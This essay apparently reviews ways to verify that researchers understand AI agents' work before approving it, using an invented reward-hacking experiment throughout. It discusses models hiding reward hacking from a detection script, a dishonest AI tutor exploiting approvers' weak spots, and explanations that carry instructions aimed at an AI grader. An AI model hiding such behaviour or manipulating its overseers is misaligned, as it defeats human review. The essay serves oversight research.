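Reviewers in the nuclear system also check the tests themselves. They mark each proposed task and simulator event as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and calculate the unsatisfactory share, which is 7 of 48 (14.6%) in an example from Scheetz and colleagues. Comprehension auditors would write their own questions, and Bodkin and colleagues don't require anyone else to review the questions before the meeting. Auditors would compare their grading in periodic retrospectives, but that wouldn't help a team that had already been examined with bad questions.

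According to the NRC, nuclear examiners visit a site only to validate and administer the examinations, and don't routinely interact with applicants. Comprehension auditors would have to work inside the laboratory for months to learn enough about the research. They would probably ask better questions as a result, but might find it harder to fail people they know. Nuclear licensing isn't completely independent either, since the NRC lets power plants prepare, supervise and grade their own written examinations under its standards.

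Bodkin and colleagues compare the audit meeting to a thesis defence, in which examiners who have read the work question its author and follow up on weak answers. But a doctoral candidate usually knows the date well in advance and is expected to prepare, even if that means understanding a chapter only the week before. Auditors give short notice because they use a few contributions to estimate how well people understand the rest, and preparing for those few would make the estimate too high.

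Thesis examiners also judge the quality of the research. In the second fictional case, they would probably have told the engineer to restore the first run to the analysis before accepting the thesis. That seems better than a pass with optional advice.

### When nobody fully understands the system

An examiner of nuclear reactor operators usually knows the right answer. The examinations draw on catalogues of the knowledge and abilities that operators need, and the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* explains that the methods largely reflect jobs at existing reactors. The NRC had to write more guidance to cover other designs, even though the physics of reactors is well understood.

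AI research has no comparable catalogue, and its methods may change before anyone could finish one. Developers also don't specify a model's behaviour line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that building a model is more like "growing" it. So an auditor can check a researcher's answer about a script against the code, but may have nothing against which to check an explanation of why a training change made a model behave better.

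This is why the audit requires so little understanding of a model's internal workings. The team in the reward-hacking example would need to know how the script treats crashed runs, but could say "we don't know" when the auditors asked why the training change works. "We don't know" is often the most accurate answer, and auditors should give it more credit than a confident guess.

However, the unexplained part may be the most dangerous. A training change could teach a model to hide reward hacking from the script instead of doing less of it. A team could understand its experiment thoroughly and pass the audit without knowing which had happened. The standard for model internals also depends on what the industry generally knows, so it would not rise just because models became riskier.

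### How close laboratories have come

No laboratory appears to have tried a comprehension audit or responded publicly to the proposal. But the audits would require outside evaluators to work inside the company, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that is hard to deceive. Bodkin and colleagues say the second level would be enough, which includes deep access for several months and the right to interview staff.

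Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company hopes to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands about them. This assumes that the company understands its own systems well, and a comprehension audit would test that assumption.

METR has already done something slightly similar. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's risk report. But METR was assessing the report, not testing whether particular people understood the research behind it.

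OpenAI's pilots are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them.

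Access is already disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale researchers said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Comprehension auditors would depend even more on access, because they would need the code, the decision records and the researchers' time.

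### Objections to the audit

Auditors may have reasons not to fail anyone. Internal auditors could face pressure from managers who want to release a model on schedule, and external auditors may depend on the laboratory for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues argue that an independent board should oversee the auditors, and that ideally the law would require external audits and prevent laboratories from choosing their own auditors.

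Some auditing organisations already limit their financial dependence on AI companies. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for its embedded work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditing organisation AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts credits for using their models. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding for audits on a larger scale.

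Auditors' ties to AI companies aren't only financial. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' independence rules applied to it. The lack of authority seems the most serious problem for comprehension audits. An NRC examiner can keep an operator out of the control room, while a voluntary auditor who blocks an important release may not be invited back. Bodkin and colleagues' reply describes what independence would take, but auditors won't have that independence until a law requires the audits.

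Another objection is that audits could produce scapegoats. A laboratory might push its researchers to delegate more and more work to agents and then blame the researchers for not understanding the results. Bodkin and colleagues respond that the whole team shares responsibility, that managers and executives must fix the problems, and that a failed audit must not lead to discipline or affect performance reviews. They also argue that the threat of a failed audit would help researchers resist pressure to delegate too much.

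These protections would help, but a ban on retaliation is hard to enforce. Managers and laboratory leaders receive the report, and in a team of three everyone will know whose answer delayed the release. A manager could pass that person over for the next project without mentioning the audit. Leaving names out of the report and withholding transcripts from managers unless there is an appeal would reduce the risk.

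There may also be too few qualified auditors. They need to know as much as specialists in the field, and most people with that knowledge could work for a laboratory instead. An auditor who didn't understand the work could easily accept a fluent but wrong answer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving auditors good access, thorough onboarding and technical support, and point to efforts to expand the profession, but they acknowledge that the market is new and small. Auditors short of time could also rely on AI to explain the work, and so develop the same problem they are supposed to detect. The review board is meant to watch for this.

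Sampling makes the shortage of experts easier to manage. Bodkin and colleagues' pilot needs only two external auditors, a third as many as Apollo is sending to OpenAI. But the same people can't easily both question researchers and test models directly, and it isn't obvious that questioning researchers is the better use of their time.

### The proposed pilot

Bodkin and colleagues propose that two external auditors conduct at least 22 audits at one laboratory over about three months. The laboratory would respond to any problems but wouldn't have to pause anything. Since outright failures may be rare, the pilot would also count smaller gaps in understanding. Its main criteria, fixed in advance, are:

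- The two auditors grade separately and agree on at least 90% of topic grades, and at least 90% of the time on whether a topic has any minor gaps.
- They finish preparing within the planned time for 90% of audits.
- At least 90% of meetings take place within the agreed period.

The pilot would also survey participants on whether the audits changed how they worked. If the auditors found enough gaps in understanding, the pilot would test whether warning signs, such as a decline in review comments, had predicted them.

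Auditors who pass most topics could meet the 90% standard for topic grades by chance. If each auditor failed a random 5% of topics, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the grades. The standard for minor gaps is harder to meet by chance if such gaps are common. If each auditor reported them in a random 30% of topics, they would agree only 58% of the time. A measure that corrects for chance agreement would be better for both standards.

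Bodkin and colleagues also recognise that finding few gaps could mean that staff understand their work well or that the audit doesn't detect poor understanding. They say the pilot can't distinguish these explanations, but a small addition might help. Some researchers could volunteer to answer questions about another team's experiment after reading only its summary, and outside graders could mark the transcripts without knowing who had done the work. If the volunteers passed about as often as the real teams, the audit would not be measuring understanding.

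## Can an AI tutor prepare a researcher to approve?

Quizzes, explanations and audits show whether people understand a piece of work. An AI tutor is meant to help them understand it before they are tested. The tutor goes through the work with the approver, finds out what they don't know, and asks them to predict results or explain steps instead of just describing these itself. Randomised trials show that AI tutors can teach well, but in most of these trials somebody already knew the right answers, which may not be the case when an agent has run a new experiment.

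### A session on the reward-hacking example

Suppose the approver in the invented example spends twenty minutes with a tutor before signing. The tutor is a language model that can read the agent's report, the counting script and the logs of all 1,000 runs. The session might go like this:

1. The tutor asks what the approver already knows. They know a lot about reward hacking but nothing about the script, so the tutor concentrates on the script.
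2. It asks them to predict how the script sorts the runs. They expect two groups, runs with reward hacking and clean runs.
3. It opens three randomly chosen logs from the second set and asks how the script would classify each one. One log stops halfway through the task, and the approver guesses that the script leaves it out.
4. They run the script on that log, and it counts the run as clean.
5. The tutor asks how they could find out whether this matters. They count the unfinished runs and find 250 in the second set and none in the first.
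6. They recalculate the rate among completed runs, get 8%, and explain why even that figure may be wrong.

The approver now has a good reason not to sign. Half the runs in the second set crashed, so three random logs include at least one crashed run about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The tutor doesn't have to notice the crashes as long as the approver looks at the logs. But if only 5% of the runs had crashed, three logs would include one only about 14% of the time.

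With less material, the same tutor could leave the approver worse off:

| What the tutor can read | What the approver probably learns |
|---|---|
| The report | How to explain the 4% fluently, with more confidence in it than before |
| The report and the script | That the script would count a crashed run as clean, but not whether any run crashed |
| The report, the script and the logs | That 250 runs crashed, if the session reaches the right logs |

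Even a tutor with full access can run a poor session. It might take all its examples from the 20 runs with reward hacking, because those are the most interesting to discuss. The tutor would then never show a crashed run, since all 20 finished.

### Trials with students

The largest trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. Many instructors built tutors or coaches that asked questions, and most made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

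The tools raised average class scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be negligible or large. The trial was also too small to show which kinds of tool worked best.

The best-known result comes from a Harvard physics course with 194 students. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) taught each student one topic with a GPT-4 tutor at home and another in an interactive class. They reported that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of 60.

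The doubling depends on how one calculates the gains. The median score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class, gains of 1.75 and 0.75. A blog post, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026), instead compares each student with their own earlier score and finds median gains of 1.58 and 1.21, so the tutor's is about 30% larger. The abstract of the published article, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), claims only that students learned "significantly more in less time". That is still impressive, because the tutor was compared with good teaching.

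*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared AI with human tutors for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When pupils got a maths question wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. After chats with LearnLM, a Google model trained to teach, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after chats with human tutors alone. The difference could be zero, since its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points. Human tutors checked each of LearnLM's 3,617 messages before pupils saw it and found five factual errors.

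AI tutors can also do harm. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment in high school mathematics with a tutor based on GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did better during practice but worse when they later worked alone. A version with guardrails designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

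### Who has the answer key?

These tutors had a lot of help. Kestin and colleagues put complete step-by-step solutions to the physics problems in GPT-4's instructions rather than rely on it to solve them. LearnLM received an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. In the trial across 19 universities, the people who designed the tools also taught the courses.

A tutor for a new experiment has no such answer key. It can check a claim about the script by running the script, but nobody has already worked out whether the agent's conclusion is right. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 17% learning gain from AI-written mathematics help, compared with under 2% without help. It also predicts that fully automatic tutors will work in subjects where the model scores highly on tests. Current models are much better than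 the ones in that study, so they should explain a script correctly more often. They may still misinterpret surprising results, which are the ones the approver needs the most help with.

How much the tutor needs to adapt to each person is also unclear. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* found four studies in high school physics that compared adaptive tutoring software with a simpler version. Only one found a significant advantage for the adaptive software. A laboratory might therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed set of good questions, which would be easier to check than a different conversation for every approver.

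### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An approver may already be a world expert on the subject, and trials with students can't show whether AI can teach such a person anything. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

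The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the moves it preferred from the alternatives it rejected. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of the program. To test this, they trained the weaker version on example positions and checked whether it improved on new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the patterns. They also dropped patterns that games between humans already captured well.

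Each grandmaster then tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards, and all four improved. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain could come from the second set being easier or from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

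The grandmasters learned entirely from examples because the researchers wanted to avoid the ways generated explanations can fail. This supports showing approvers actual logs. A laboratory could also check whether a tutor's lesson helps a weaker model find planted faults before a researcher spends time on it, although nobody seems to have tried this.

However, a puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is the better player. But an approver has to recognise when the agent is wrong, and practice at predicting its conclusions might make this harder.

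### Models that teach people about themselves

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to a tutor for understanding AI models. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a user, estimates what the user knows, and uses that estimate to help the user understand the model. Traditional interpretability research examines a model's internal workings without the model's participation.

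Kim and colleagues warn that the method may sacrifice completeness, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work on models that might be deceptive. Deciding whether a training change reduces reward hacking could easily be work of this kind. The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the explanation depends on how the conversation goes. Two approvers could therefore ask the same tutor about the same experiment and get different accounts of it.

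### Help with reading code

AI help can take up attention without improving understanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read six short Java programs, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot available. The students answered four questions without AI after each program. Throughout, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed a button when they felt it. Slower reactions indicate that the main task is taking more attention.

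Reactions were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, but the students didn't rate those tasks as more demanding. Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the questions, when the chatbot was no longer available, if the students had used it beforehand. The average score was nearly the same, 3.22 out of 4 with the chatbot and 3.23 without. The programs were easy enough that students got full marks about half the time, so the study could have missed a benefit on harder code. White and colleagues acknowledge that extra mental effort can be a sign of useful engagement.

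The students' habits are more worrying for sign-off. About a quarter read the chatbot's explanations instead of the code, and one "almost exclusively read the LLM output". An approver who did this would know the tutor's explanation of the script but could not tell whether it was true.

An older tool called Ivie attaches its explanations to the AI-generated code they describe, which may make it easier to keep looking at the code. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) mention Ivie in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, which covers 31 studies from 2022 to 2024. They conclude that assistants of that period often gave inaccurate or unclear explanations.

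How people use an assistant matters too. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked only conceptual questions did well on the quiz. Some commercial coding tools now have learning modes that encourage this kind of use, but no published study seems to have tested whether these modes prepare anyone to approve an agent's work.

### When a good explanation is a bad sign

People can trust an AI more after reading its explanations without becoming better at judging its work. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real code changes. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change, with one of three levels of explanation.

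| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and detailed notes on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |

Participants trusted the AI significantly more with the full explanation than with none, and agreed with it significantly more often when it gave reasons than when it gave only a recommendation. They took about two and a half minutes per change in all three conditions. (An error in the random assignment paired some changes with some conditions too often, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves.)

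Every recommendation matched what the software project had decided, so people who agreed more often were right more often. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. If participants had followed wrong recommendations as often as right ones, they would have rejected a third of the wrong ones without any explanation but only 11% when given reasons.

The detailed notes may have helped people think for themselves. All the comments that questioned the AI's reasoning came from participants who saw the detailed notes. One of them noticed that the argument contradicted the recommendation. Agreement was lower with the notes than with reasons alone, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A tutor that ties each claim to a specific line or log would at least give the approver something to check.

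A tutor built on the same model as the agent may also repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent treated every unflagged log as clean, the tutor may accept that choice and explain it so convincingly that the approver stops questioning it. The explanation may not match the agent's actual reason, because a model's persuasive reasoning can be unfaithful to the criteria behind its decision (*Interpreting Agentic Systems*). People already find such mistakes hard to spot. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 51% reported difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code written by agents.

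All of this can happen even if the tutor is honest. A dishonest tutor would be more dangerous than a dishonest report, because a good tutor learns where the approver's knowledge is weakest and therefore which faults they are least likely to notice. No published experiment seems to have measured how often tutors mislead approvers, accidentally or deliberately.

### Answers without understanding

If approvers have to pass a quiz after the session, the tutor may end up teaching them the answers. An approver who only repeated what the tutor had just said would pass without understanding the research, and this would happen often if the tutor had seen the questions in advance.

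The LearnLM trial suggests how far success right after a lesson can overstate learning. After a chat with LearnLM, 93.0% of pupils who had just missed a question got it right on the second try, compared with 65.4% after a written hint, a gap of about 28 percentage points. On the first question of the next topic, the gap was only 10 points (66.2% against 56.2%). The questions differed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but a laboratory that tested approvers only on what the tutor had just covered would probably overestimate their understanding.

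### Making the tutor safer

One remedy is to run the tutor on a different model from the agent, preferably from another company, so that it would be less likely to share the agent's errors. The explain-back experiment took this precaution with its grader, but no trial seems to have compared tutors built on the agent's model with tutors built on a different one. A second model also doesn't help with a mistake that both models make. Few developers currently have even this protection, since only 12% in the survey reported relying on another AI tool to review agents' code.

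Raw data can expose a mistake that both models share, but only if the approver looks at the data. The students in White and colleagues' experiment could see the code, and a quarter still relied on the chatbot's text. A session should therefore require the approver to open some logs, and ordinary software should pick them at random so that the tutor can't influence the choice. The AlphaZero study shows that experts can learn from raw examples, but it didn't compare examples with explanations. No trial has tested this approach on sign-off.

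A later test without AI has the most evidence behind it, at least as a measure of learning. The trial across 19 universities relied on such tests, and in the high school mathematics experiment they revealed harm that did not appear in the practice scores. Nobody seems to have tried one on researchers who had just worked with a tutor. The questions would need a source other than the tutor's lesson or the agent's report. A colleague who had looked at the logs could write them, and should include at least one about something the tutor never mentioned.

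## Would a check catch a hollow approval?

A check could improve sign-off in three ways. It could detect an approver who doesn't understand the work and hold the approval back. It could deter people from signing work they haven't read, because they would expect questions about it. And it could help approvers find flaws, because they would look at the script and the logs to answer the questions.

A check can achieve one of these effects and fail at another. An audit a month after the sign-off may deter careless signatures but come too late to stop someone building on a flawed result. A quiz that everyone eventually passes catches nobody, but it may still lead a few people to find the crashed runs in the reward-hacking example. The evidence on all three effects comes from beginners' programming, flight simulators and experiments on AI advice, not from research sign-off.

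### False passes and false holds

A false pass occurs when an approver who doesn't understand the work passes the check, and a false hold occurs when one who does understand it fails. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 approvals in a month and 30 of them are hollow. Suppose also that its check catches 70% of the hollow approvals and wrongly holds 10% of the others.

| | Check holds the approval | Check lets it through | Total |
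|---|---|---|---|
| Approver does not understand | 21 | 9 (false passes) | 30 |
| Approver understands | 7 (false holds) | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Out of 100 approvals, the check stops 21 hollow ones, misses 9 and delays 7 sound ones. This lowers the share of hollow signatures from 30% to 12.5% (9 of the 72 that get through), so a colleague has more reason to trust a signature. Three quarters of the people the check holds up don't understand the work.

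The same check would give much worse results in a laboratory with few hollow approvals. If only 5 in 100 were hollow, it would stop three or four of them and delay nine or ten people who understood their work. No laboratory seems to have published its rate of hollow approvals, so we don't know which case is more realistic.

A check can also stop a hollow approval without stopping a wrong result. Suppose one in ten of the hollow approvals covers a seriously flawed result. The check then holds back about two of the three flawed results, but their approvers may learn enough to pass the second time without noticing the flaw.

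### Passing the gate and failing the repair

The best evidence on false passes is the explain-back experiment, in which beginners faced a gate: they had to explain AI-written code before they could use it. All 26 people in the gate group had to pass every gate they met, and 10 later failed to repair the planted fault. One could read this as a false-pass rate of 38%.

That is probably too harsh, because eight of the 26 people who wrote their code by hand also failed the repair, and they presumably understood most of what they had written. A person can understand how a program works and still run out of time while fixing it.

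A rough calculation can allow for this. Suppose people who understand their code fail the repair 31% of the time, as the group that worked by hand did, and people who don't understand it fail 77% of the time, as the group with unrestricted AI did. The gate group's failure rate of 38% would then mean that about 4 of its 26 members didn't understand the code. Both assumptions are crude, since some people with unrestricted AI asked it questions until they understood the code. With groups this small, the true number could easily be zero or eight.

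At least one participant seems likely to have passed the check without understanding the code. Sankaranarayanan describes a participant whose explanations mostly restated the code, and treats this as gaming the system. That participant must eventually have satisfied the grader, and then ran out of time on the repair.

The experiment provides less evidence about how well the gate detects people who don't understand. The grader rejected 240 of 412 explanations, but people could try again until they passed. First attempts might be more informative, but Sankaranarayanan doesn't report whether people with poor first explanations were more likely to fail the repair. A laboratory that ran such a gate could easily keep the first scores and find out.

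The participants in the repair phase also knew that something was broken, which an approver usually doesn't.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a way to test reviewers without asking them questions. An organisation could plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who missed one would take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The organisation could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex.

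A single missed error is weak evidence against a person, since programmers in the Java experiment missed some errors even in their own code. Review times are easy to fake, because anyone can leave a report open. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that people may start trying to score well on the measure, and that managers could use the data for surveillance.

### Does the prospect of questions make people check more?

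Automation bias can be strong even when people know that a machine makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

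On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was not always right, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Overall, they responded correctly to more events than the students without the aid (89 against 84), so the aid was still worth having.

Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to make researchers more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues report a similar link in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

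But feeling accountable is different from being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. In a later analysis, those who felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. A laboratory that imposes audits therefore can't be sure they will make its researchers feel accountable.

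Perhaps the pilots already took so much responsibility for their flying that the experiment had little to add. Two other experiments are more encouraging:

- In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable.
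- Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or none, for ten months. Accountable forecasters were more accurate.

The forecasters did best when they were accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts rather than for their reasoning. A comprehension audit is closer to accountability for reasoning, because it examines what people understood and doesn't penalise errors of scientific judgement. There is often little alternative in research, since a laboratory may not learn for months whether a result was right.

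The forecasters weren't overseeing a machine, and Wilkins notes in a thesis that it is unclear whether older findings on accountability apply to work with automated systems. But a failed audit could delay a model's release, a far more serious consequence than participants in an experiment face. Some deterrent effect seems likely, but the pilots' results give good reason not to assume it is large.

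### Does being made to think help people catch errors?

A comprehension check could also work by making approvers think at the right moment. Researchers call design features that do this "cognitive forcing functions". For example, an interface might ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such designs with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, that is, accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

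The experiment's 199 participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. That might favour researchers as a group, though a researcher with many reports to review may not enjoy thinking hard about each one.

Later experiments tested variations of the idea, with mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Another had to work out how the result would change if a key step changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

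The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and they didn't add to mental load. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful. For the reward-hacking example, this suggests asking "What does the 4% assume about runs that did not finish?" before asking what would happen if the script skipped them. Prediction may still be a good way to test understanding, as Barrett and colleagues expect, even if it is a poor way to prompt understanding.

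Extra effort doesn't seem to help by itself. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts, with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. A partial explanation, which left people to work out the rest, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more.

One reason may be that a full explanation made the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A laboratory might therefore gain as much from linking every number in a report to its logs as from a quiz. For example, an approver could click on "500 runs" and see that 250 of them had crashed.

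Forcing designs sometimes fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who dislike effortful thinking.

A drop in overreliance can also be misleading, because people may just have become more suspicious of everything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial with 400 participants that tested a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the trial. But they generally didn't make people better at accepting good advice while rejecting bad, and some participants became more confident after deciding badly. A check with the same effect on approvers would stop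 more flawed results, but it would also delay more of the sound ones.

### Ways to pass without understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth can lead approvers to overrate their understanding. In the original 2002 experiments, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the plots of films.

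An approver who has just read a fluent summary may feel equally sure they can explain the 4%. Asking them to write the explanation before they decide whether to sign should make them less sure, but that doubt will improve the decision only if they then check the script or the logs.

Other failures involve luck, preparation or cheating. Most of the remedies remain untested.

| How the check fails | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
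|---|---|---|
| The approver guesses correctly | More questions, or written answers | Probability supports it, but no trial on sign-off |
| A team crams before an audit | Short notice, follow-up questions, records from the time | None |
| An AI supplies the answers | Live answers, with no AI help in forming them | None |
| The summary contains the answers | Remove questions that a reader of the summary can answer | None for sign-off |
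| The approver overrates their own understanding | Explain first, then decide whether to sign | Experiments with everyday devices, not sign-off |
| An explanation contains instructions to the AI grader | Tell the grader to ignore them, and have a person reread a sample | None |

Cramming is a problem only if it happens after the researcher signs, so it matters for audits but not for quiz gates. Older records may not expose it, because an agent may have written them, and even a clear, detailed decision log doesn't prove that any person understood the decision.

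Honest people may also misremember what they checked. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that were not there. A researcher could likewise tell an auditor in good faith that they had seen 500 finished runs when they had not. Auditors could guard against this by comparing the answer with a record of the files the researcher opened before signing.

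It is hardest to stop researchers from using answers from an AI when the check is a software gate. Sankaranarayanan's plugin reversed edits when participants tried to bypass the gate by changing the file directly, but this doesn't prove who wrote an explanation. An oral audit is safer, but an AI assistant that displays the work during the audit could also suggest answers, so the auditors would have to watch the screen.

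The grader can also be a weak point. Sankaranarayanan took the sensible precaution of telling the grading model to ignore any instructions inside a participant's code or explanation, but the paper doesn't report any attempt to get around it.

Questions that a researcher can answer from the summary alone should be the easiest failure to fix. Before using a quiz, a laboratory could give another model the questions and only the summary, then remove any question the model answered correctly much more often than chance. This would remove the question about the reward-hacking rate but probably not the one about crashed runs. The test takes almost no effort, but it can't show that the remaining questions measure understanding.

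### How many audits does it take to find a failure?

An audit programme examines only a sample of contributions, so it may miss a problem even if every audit works perfectly. If a share f of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick n contributions independently at random, all n pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

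With f = 10%, the chance that at least one of 22 audits finds a failure is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, which is why Bodkin and colleagues propose at least 22 audits for their pilot. Their calculation assumes that an audit never misses a failure. If audits catch only 60% of failures, the chance that a random audit finds one drops from 10% to 6%, and the chance that at least one of 22 audits does so drops to 1 − 0.94²², or about 74%.

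| Share of contributions that should fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one, if audits catch every failure | If audits catch 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 76 |
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 25% | 9 | 15 |

Random selection matters here. If the auditors took all 22 contributions from two teams, they could miss a serious problem in a third.

Audits can also produce false holds. If auditors wrongly fail 5% of teams that understand their work, a laboratory where every team does will still have at least one failure in 22 audits about 68% of the time. One failure is a reason to look more closely, which is how Bodkin and colleagues would use it, but not proof of a wider loss of understanding.

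The same formula gives a rough idea of how well audits deter careless approval. A researcher responsible for a tenth of the laboratory's contributions has about a 90% chance that at least one of the 22 audits will pick their work. For a researcher responsible for 1%, the chance is about 20%. Unless a failed audit has serious consequences, many people could expect to get away with a careless signature. By contrast, a quiz gate tests every approver every time, but the only consequence of failing is having to try again.

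### Why a pilot without failures proves little

If all 22 audits in the pilot end in a pass, the formula shows why we can't tell whether the researchers understood the work well or the audit was weak.

Let f be the share of contributions that should fail, and d the share of those failures that an audit catches. The chance of 22 passes in a row is (1 − f × d)²², which depends only on the product f × d. If 2% of contributions should fail and the audit catches all of them, the chance of 22 passes is 64%. It is also 64% if 20% should fail and the audit catches a tenth of them. More audits would give a better estimate of the product but would not determine f or d individually.

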